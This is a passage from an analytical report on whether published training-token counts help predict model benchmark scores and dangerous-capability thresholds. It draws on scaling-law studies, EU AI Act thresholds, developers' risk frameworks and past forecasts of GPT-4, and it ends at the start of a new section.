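All these laws assume that scores improve smoothly. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and found that scores improved smoothly on only 18. If scores on most tasks change irregularly, an accurate token count isn't enough to make a forecast for any one of those tasks reliable.

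Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues averaged only the 17 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had already scored 10 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues present their direct law as a challenge to the view that scores are unpredictable, but they fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also found that each task has a minimum amount of compute below which forecasts become unreliable. Both teams therefore excluded many of the cases where irregular behaviour is most likely.

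Noise also makes some benchmarks harder to predict. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, compared each benchmark's signal (how widely it separates different models) with its noise (how much a model's score fluctuates near the end of training). It then used models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 47% of the variation in prediction accuracy across benchmarks. Some single tasks, including HellaSwag, were more predictable than averages over many tasks. But HellaSwag was the least predictable of the four single tasks in Gadre and colleagues' table, so a task's predictability also depends on the models and the method.

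The evidence supports forecasts for tasks that weaker models can already partly do. It is much less helpful for a new, very hard test on which every existing model scores near zero, because forecasters have no upward trend to extrapolate.

### Models from different developers

An outsider usually has to compare models with different data, designs and post-training. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, is the closest test of predicting scores from published token counts across such models. Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with training compute spanning a factor of 100,000. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then converted the loss into a score with an S-curve fitted to models from different developers.

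Owen expressed each loss as "scaled compute", the compute that a model with the ideal balance of parameters and tokens would need to reach the same loss. For example, Llama 3-70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. An ideally balanced model would have needed 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (42% less) under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, or 6.1 × 10²⁴ (3% less) under the original ones. A forecaster who already knows the compute can use the token count to make this correction, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the constants.

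To backtest the method, Owen hid the results of the stronger models and predicted them from the weaker ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts of average scores missed by about 6 points. Forecasts for single tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, missed by an average of 18 points, according to Owen's full paper. Most of these tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially tasks with multiple-choice scoring. Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they reached, and were poor when all the known models still had low scores.

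These backtests predate reasoning models and cover only scale. Owen's method leaves out differences between developers, which have probably grown since then because post-training now accounts for more of a model's ability.

#### Using scores that are already known

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by using a model's scores on common benchmarks to predict its scores on harder ones. It combines results for 77 open base models from 21 families into three measures, which account for about 97% of the variation in scores. The most important, PC-1, is the measure of general ability that Pimpale and colleagues later used in their backtest.

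Within each family, PC-1 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. But the lines differed between families, because some developers got more ability from the same compute. A forecast based on known scores, unlike one based on compute, already includes this difference.

The team fitted its method to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B and tested it on 30 larger ones. It chose tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that ability at them seems to appear suddenly as models grow. The known scores predicted results on these tasks much more accurately than compute did. With so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth S-curves. The team also registered its formulas in advance, and they remained accurate on 20 models released later.

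The method also works for closed models. Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. This is weaker evidence than the test on open models, because each benchmark had only one or two held-out models. An outsider could have made these forecasts without knowing GPT-4's compute, parameters or tokens. But somebody must first test the model on the common benchmarks, which outsiders generally can't do before its release.

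#### What size and tokens predict across 92 open models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much the published facts about a model help predict its scores. They gathered 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released from 2019 to 2024. For each, they recorded the parameter count, number of training tokens, design details and data composition.

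They split the models into three groups and predicted the scores in each group from the other two. The simplest forecast was the median score of the models in those two groups. They compared this with a simple formula based on parameters and tokens, and with a more flexible method based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models by criteria such as whether they were trained on more than a certain number of tokens. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

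| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens, simple formula | Size and tokens, decision trees | All features, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge), five examples given | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

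Using model size and training token count together cut the error by 61% on GSM8K and 68% on MMLU, compared with guessing the median. Adding all the other features brought only another 0.9 and 0.4 points. Size and token count are therefore very useful to someone who knows nothing else about an open model. But the team always used the two together, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the token count. Since an open model's size is already public, only the improvement over using size alone would count in favour of publishing the token count.

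The other features helped most on HumanEval and LAMBADA, where the share of code in the training data mattered. Models with more than 20% to 25% code did better at programming and worse at several language tasks. The EU form doesn't collect this share, but Liu and colleagues estimated the mix of training data in open base models. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, then used another model to sort the texts into categories such as web pages, books and code. The share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the documented share in the training data. Closed chatbots don't normally give outsiders this kind of access.

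The errors in the table are lower than a real forecaster should expect. The three groups mixed old and new models, so the method could use later models, or others from the same family, to predict an earlier one. This is interpolation, or filling gaps within known data, but a forecast for a new frontier model has to go beyond that data. Decision trees are particularly bad at this because once a model has more training tokens than any in the sample, further tokens don't change the prediction. The team gives a range of 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens for its data, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion.

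The sample also excludes mixture-of-experts models and all models with post-training, and therefore all reasoning models. Most frontier models belong to at least one of these excluded groups. Liu and colleagues also note that the sample has few models with more than 50 billion parameters, and that developers' choices about which models to release openly may have skewed it.

### Forecasting from the date

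Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes it possible to forecast scores without any figures for data, parameters or compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They assume that every model has a single level of capability, *M*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, *B*, and a slope, *a*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*M* − *B*)))

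A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. To fix the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The team estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets readers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

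Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach on a different scale, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. For each benchmark, Epoch publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. A forecaster can extend the index to a future date and then use the curve to find the expected score. Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, partly to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

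A single capability score can't describe specialised models well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their scores implied on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Information about the training mix might help predict such differences, but a total token count wouldn't.

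Forecasts by date also go wrong when the pace of progress changes. Ho and colleagues calculated that someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without explicit reasoning have improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The faster growth coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which pre-training token counts don't cover. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers as it has in programming and mathematics.

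The trend may be shifting again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The score is about five points above the straight-line forecast of 168.8 for early December 2026, but within the 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

### What a token count adds to other figures

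If a forecaster already knows the training compute, the token count only helps correct for an unusual balance between parameters and tokens. For Llama 3-70B, this correction lowers the effective compute by 3% to 42%. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, that lowers the predicted score of a model that scores around 50% by between a quarter of a point and 5 points. The upper end is large enough to matter, but only if the re-estimated constants also hold for models this large.

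A token count adds even less if a forecaster has the model's scores on several benchmarks. Those scores already reflect what the model gained from its data, as well as the effects of data quality and post-training. In principle, a token count could still help predict a test of obscure facts better than a test of reasoning, because two models with the same average score might have been trained on different amounts of text. Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether adding token counts would improve their forecasts.

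The case for combining a token count with a release date is stronger, because the date contains no information about one particular model. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability grows with compute inside three generations of Llama models:

*M* = *k* ln *C* + *b*

On average, *k* was 0.168, and *b* rises over time as developers find better methods. If the number of parameters is fixed, training on 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion takes four times the compute and raises *M* by 0.23. The best models have gained about 0.55 in *M* a year, so this equals roughly five months of progress, or about 6 points on Epoch's published index. Estimates from the three Llama generations range from four to six months. The 90% interval for the forecast by date is wider, at 9.8 points, or about eight months of progress at 14 points a year. The 1.6-fold discrepancy between tokenizers would be worth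 less than two months.

A model's release date also affects how much capability a given token count predicts. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would match a model of the same size trained on 40 trillion and released about nine months earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, and using the separate figures for the three Llama generations would put that gap anywhere from about six months to a year. A forecaster who compares token counts without considering release dates could easily rank an old model above a better new one.

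To combine the two figures, a forecaster also needs to know whether a dataset is large for its time. The trend by date already includes the usual growth in dataset size, so 40 trillion tokens should raise a forecast only if other leading models released around the same time used fewer. Outsiders can't tell from the EU form what is usual at the frontier, because its top band is open-ended.

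## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A model's training token count can help outsiders work out whether it has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold based on compute. The count is much less useful when the threshold is based on tested ability, because models trained on similar amounts of data can differ greatly in skills such as hacking or laboratory biology.

### The EU's compute threshold

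The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can contest this. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the recital, compute is an approximation for capability, and the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

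Because compute is roughly 6*ND*, each token count implies a minimum number of active parameters for reaching the threshold.

| Tokens seen | Active parameters needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,667 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 167 billion |
| 40 trillion | 42 billion |
| 556 trillion | 3 billion |

A model in the lowest text band on the EU form, under 1 billion tokens, cannot have crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on text alone, because that would take a far larger model than any developer has built. The top band is little help in determining whether a model crossed the threshold unless the parameter count is also known. Training a model with 3 billion parameters, such as SmolLM3, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would need 556 trillion tokens, more than twice the 240-trillion-token web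 collection that Mohri and colleagues considered.

An exact token count is most useful for open-weight models near the threshold, but it can still fail to settle whether a model crosses it. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3% short of the threshold. The EU total also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. If reinforcement learning added 3.75%, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, V4-Pro would be just over the threshold. The larger Apertus 1.5 model, with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion text tokens, would use 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one pass over its text and 1.4 × 10²⁵ in two. Whether it crosses the threshold therefore depends on the number of epochs, which the EU form doesn't collect.

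For the largest models, other public facts make it easier to tell whether training passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest training run so far, for Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for current hardware, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

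Regulators don't have to make such estimates, because developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the AI Office can request documentation that includes training compute and the number of data points. The public form is mainly useful to people who don't have this access.

### Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that is under 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, lists the criteria:

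- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens";
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
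- the number of registered end users.

Token counts thus have a formal role in EU law, but the annex sets no token threshold and assigns no weights to its criteria. The words "quality or size" also allow the Commission to designate a model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset. That flexibility makes sense given how much filtering can change a token's value, but it means an outsider couldn't predict a designation even from an exact token count.

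### The lower limit for biological models

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ operations but has no separate threshold for biological models.

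The lower limit reflected the possibility that a specialised model could become hazardous with far less compute than a chatbot. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released a month after the revocation, illustrates the difference between the two limits. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. That comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 22 times the old biological limit but less than a quarter of the EU threshold. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to almost exactly 10²³ FLOP.

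A count of biological tokens would be more useful for forecasting than most counts on the EU form, because it would reveal a specialised dataset that doesn't show up in general totals. Developers could enter it under "Other". But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, so a DNA model like Evo 2 probably doesn't have to file the form.

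OpenAI left "Other" blank in its filings for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it didn't treat biological sequences as a separate modality. The training data may still include sequences written as ordinary letters in scientific papers or databases, which OpenAI could have counted as text.

### How companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems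 and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

None of these definitions mentions data or compute. OpenAI relies on benchmarks, tests run by its own experts and assessments by outside organisations. For High biological capability, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores on four tests with human experts' performance. Astra sometimes refused to answer for safety reasons, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as successes.

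| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treated the model as High because it passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI also said that two of the tests may be too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. Safety training changes how often the model refuses, so a forecaster could predict the model's knowledge correctly and still misjudge the reported score.

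The thresholds also change. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern on a protein-binding test and an 80% win rate over existing software on a DNA-design test. The Astra card lists the earlier thresholds for these tests as 30% and 90%, and retires both tests. OpenAI based the preliminary thresholds for their replacements partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI has often applied High safeguards before it had firm evidence. The company said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could meaningfully help novices in biology, but that the model was on the cusp of doing so. It made a similar precautionary decision for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. A forecast of OpenAI's classifications therefore has to account for the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

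A model's classification can also depend on how long it thinks during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because of its results at very high reasoning effort, although OpenAI deployed it at low effort. Even at the higher setting, it did worse than the main GPT-5.5 model, especially on long tasks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also base their decisions on tests. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain biological or similar weapons. In one trial, people planned a hypothetical biological attack with or without the model, and those who had it scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's policy then had no formal threshold for cyber skills, although the company tested them.

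Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold in its early-warning tests, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Google DeepMind took this as a sign that a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so the alert served as a short-term forecast based on test results.

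Both companies have also used inputs to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. Under its original 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise. Training a model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, without changing its size, would quadruple its compute. Two models in the EU's top text band can therefore differ by an amount that would have called for a new assessment under Anthropic's policies.

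### Three OpenAI models with the same text band

The table sets OpenAI's EU filings beside its classifications of the same models.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Below High | High | Critical |
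| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | Below High |

OpenAI's models crossed two cyber thresholds in less than nine months while the text band stayed the same, so the band couldn't have helped predict either crossing. An exact token count might have shown growth, but none of the scaling laws for loss or ordinary benchmarks includes a point at which a model begins to break into well-protected software.

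The video band and the cyber rating both rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but this is probably a coincidence, since hours of video have no obvious connection with finding software flaws.

In December 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity. It then released GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming version with much stronger cyber skills that was still below High. Two months after the December assessment, in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI extended the safeguards for High models to a general-purpose model in March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

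The evidence for the second crossing came mainly from long, realistic tests. OpenAI's experts had earlier asked GPT-5.5 to attack a set of widely used, well-protected software projects, and it produced no working critical-severity exploit against the standard configuration of any of them. Astra took 29 hours to break into a test version of a web browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. Experts supervised for safety but gave no technical guidance.

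In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra found serious flaws in real products but never succeeded against a fully protected target. It also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. The Critical rating therefore depends partly on how OpenAI weighed conflicting test results and on what it counted as well protected.

OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out that its model had Critical cyber capability. It then tested the model for several more weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI needed this testing even though it already knew the training data, compute and loss, so an outsider who knew only a token total had little prospect of predicting the rating.

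Some other details on the EU form are more useful for interpreting these tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack a browser component through known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of them during training. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the EU form, OpenAI's web crawl ended in May 2026, which supports using the newer flaws, though OpenAI collected some other data as late as 6 August.

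A later version of Astra could cross another threshold without any change to the filing. OpenAI held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions while it improved security, and restarted one on 28 August.

### Why a small share of the data can matter most

Hazardous knowledge may come from a tiny part of the training data. Suppose a dataset of 10 trillion tokens includes 1 billion tokens of specialised biology papers. Removing them would cut the total by 0.01%, far too little to notice in a published figure, but could greatly reduce the model's knowledge of the subject.

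O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the removed subjects and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They were also far more resistant to fine-tuning on the missing material, with up to 300 million tokens, than models whose developers had added safeguards only after pre-training.

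Anthropic reported a similar but smaller effect in August 2025. Filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy by about a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction, with little effect on its other abilities.

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of biological sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting sequences from those viruses. Viral genomes are short, so including them would hardly change the total of 9.3 trillion tokens. Two versions of the model with nearly identical token counts could therefore differ in the ability that most concerns biosecurity experts.

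A forecaster could infer only so much from knowing that training data was filtered, because filtering has limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information provided in context, for example by a search tool. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, recovered part of Evo 2's missing ability by fine-tuning it. Filtering may also work less well for cybersecurity, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

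OpenAI's EU filings describe the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but don't specify which subjects the company removed or how much text it cut. If a developer disclosed that it had removed specialised biological material and measured the effect, that would give forecasters a better reason to lower their estimate of biological risk than any change in the total token count.

### Whether scale still predicts hazardous ability

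Despite these examples, hazardous abilities have tended to rise with general ability. Carrying out a cyberattack requires planning, writing code and recovering from mistakes, as ordinary programming does. Better reading and reasoning also help with laboratory problems, even if the developer added no specialised data. If scale improves all these skills, a token count can help predict average hazardous ability, because training compute depends partly on the number of tokens.

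Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this view. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. OpenAI's largest training run then produced the company's first model with a Critical cyber rating. In biology, the outside tester SecureBio gave Astra its highest score yet, 57.8%, on a set of virology questions.

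These are mostly trends over time, so they don't separate the effect of more data from the effects of better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Progress was also much less even than the overall trend suggests. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from the Astra system card. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
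| Cyber | Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Cyber | Breaking out of restricted software environments | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Cyber | Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Biology | Reproducing published biological AI models | 69% | 83% |
| Biology | SecureBio's human pathogen test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Predicting whether virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
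| Biology | Predicting the effects of protein mutations (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Biology | Designing DNA that binds to chosen proteins (win rate over existing software) | 13.7% | 11.3% |

Astra improved greatly in all three cyber tests. In biology, it clearly improved at reproducing published models, a task that relies heavily on programming, and at predicting the effects of mutations. Its other three biology results were flat or slightly lower. Refusals and differences between test versions may account for some of the variation, but the contrast between the two fields is too large for a single measure of scale to predict performance in both well.

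GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. It found more software flaws than its predecessor, but its score on a group of general biochemistry tests rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that GPT-5.5 showed no broad increase in biological capabilities of national-security concern over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests.

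Scale is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting the next generation of models to be more dangerous on average, but a poor one for predicting which threshold a particular model will cross. Someone who knew only that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run might have forecast large gains in both cybersecurity and biological design, and would have been right only about cybersecurity.

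## How past forecasts turned out

Few people have forecast a large model's abilities from its size and training data, and fewer published the forecast before the results were known. In some of the best-known examples, the forecaster waited for a developer to release a model, looked up its parameter and token counts, and checked whether its scores fit an older trend. This tests the formula, but not the forecaster's ability to predict those counts.

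### Extending the trend from GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave scores for eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used them to project how larger models would do. To compare different kinds of task, Finnveden rescaled every score:

rescaled score = (*s* − *r*) / (*m* − *r*)

Here *s* is the model's score, *r* is the score from guessing and *m* is Finnveden's estimate of the highest possible score. On a yes-or-no task with a maximum of 95%, for example, a score of 77% becomes 60%. Finnveden then fitted straight lines and S-curves relating these scores to loss, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate the parameters and data needed for each loss. Finnveden preferred the S-curves as a central guess but thought their predictions were more likely to be too low than too high.

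The first test came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Google didn't report a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The trend's prediction for PaLM therefore depended partly on the published token count. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. PaLM did better than the trend on SuperGLUE, a mixed set of language tasks, and worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to.

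Finnveden warned against reading much into the average, because it weighted every category equally for no particular reason. Two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. Since PaLM landed on the trend, the extra scale may have improved performance slightly less than predicted.

In 2023 Finnveden added two more models and replaced Kaplan and colleagues' laws with the Chinchilla law. The new law implied faster progress for the same compute, so these models tested a slightly different forecast from the 2020 one. The only figures for Google's PaLM-2, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, came from a press leak. Finnveden took the model to be as good as an ideally balanced one trained with 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2 scored slightly above the trend at the lower compute figure and slightly below it at the higher one, so this 3.6-fold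 uncertainty made it impossible to tell whether the forecast had been too high or too low.

Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks Finnveden had been tracking.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 95.3% | On trend |
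| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | Below |

The average was again on the trend, but this is weak support for the method. Two of the four scores were so close to the maximum that GPT-4 could hardly have beaten the forecast by much. The compute estimate was also very uncertain, since it is one of Epoch AI's "speculative" figures.

### A forecast made a month before GPT-4

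McAleese had to guess the inputs as well. McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* appeared in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model, and worked towards a benchmark score in four steps:

1. McAleese assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 chips for one to six months. This gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with half of the probability between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴.
2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3. McAleese therefore assumed 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and took a matching total of 4 trillion tokens from the Chinchilla paper.
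3. The original Chinchilla constants turned these figures into a loss of 1.873.
4. A straight line through the losses and MMLU scores of five older models turned that loss into a score.

McAleese's *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* gives the forecast for GPT-4's MMLU score as 79.4%, though a copy of the original post has 78.9%. The actual score was 86.4%. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the forecast.

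McAleese calculated that the forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score was off by 8.1% of the true score, and called it fairly accurate. A reader objected that the number of wrong answers is a better measure for a model that gets most questions right. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 1.5 times the actual 13.6%.

The reader had a point, since 8.1% makes the forecast sound better than it was. The record before GPT-4 was 75.2%, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by 11.2 points, while McAleese missed by 7.0. His calculation predicted a little over a third of the improvement. That is a modest success, but it counts against the view in *gpt-4 prediction*, a sceptical post from before the release, that nobody could make numerical forecasts of GPT-4 that were more than "trivially informed".

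#### Whether the errors cancelled

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on. An unconfirmed leak claimed 1.8 trillion parameters, of which 280 billion were active, and 13 trillion training tokens, counting two passes over text and four over code. The 6*ND* formula then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, but the match may not be independent confirmation because Epoch AI could have used the same leak.

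If the leak is right, rerunning McAleese's calculation can show which wrong guess caused the error. The table gives the results with the original Chinchilla constants, which McAleese used, and with Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 re-estimates. Each rerun refits the straight line to the same five older models.

| Inputs | MMLU forecast, original constants | MMLU forecast, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
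| McAleese's guesses (175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens) | 78.9% | 73.0% |
| Leaked parameter count only (280 billion, 4 trillion) | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Leaked token count only (175 billion, 13 trillion) | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| Both leaked figures (280 billion, 13 trillion) | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4's actual score | 86.4% | 86.4% |

Of the past forecasts, McAleese's forecast of GPT-4 is the strongest case for publishing token counts. With the original constants, the token count accounts for nearly all of the error. If OpenAI had announced "13 trillion tokens" in February 2023, McAleese could have forecast GPT-4's score to within a point, even with the wrong number of parameters.

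Both input guesses were too low, so their errors didn't cancel, but errors in the method may have. McAleese assumed that GPT-4 would contain no important advances in algorithms, which should have made the forecast too low. With the re-estimated constants, it would have been 7 points too low even with the right inputs. The original constants predicted a larger gain from extra data, which seems to have made up for the omitted advances by luck.

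The result is also sensitive to the line used in the last step, which is based on only five models. A reader of the original post fitted a different equation to the same chart, and that equation gives a perfect score at a loss of 1.830. The leaked figures give almost exactly that loss, so the equation would have predicted a score of 100% for GPT-4. McAleese's line and the original constants would give 93% if all 1.8 trillion parameters were counted instead of only the active ones.

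McAleese's forecast of the loss itself can't be checked. OpenAI published a loss of about 1.2 bits per word, but measured it on its own code, which isn't comparable with the mixed text behind the Chinchilla law. McAleese also converted the figure in the wrong direction, getting 1.73 in the Chinchilla law's units instead of 0.83. The retrospective's final estimate of 1.85 came partly from working backwards from GPT-4's MMLU score, so comparing it with the forecast is circular.

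### OpenAI's own forecast of GPT-4

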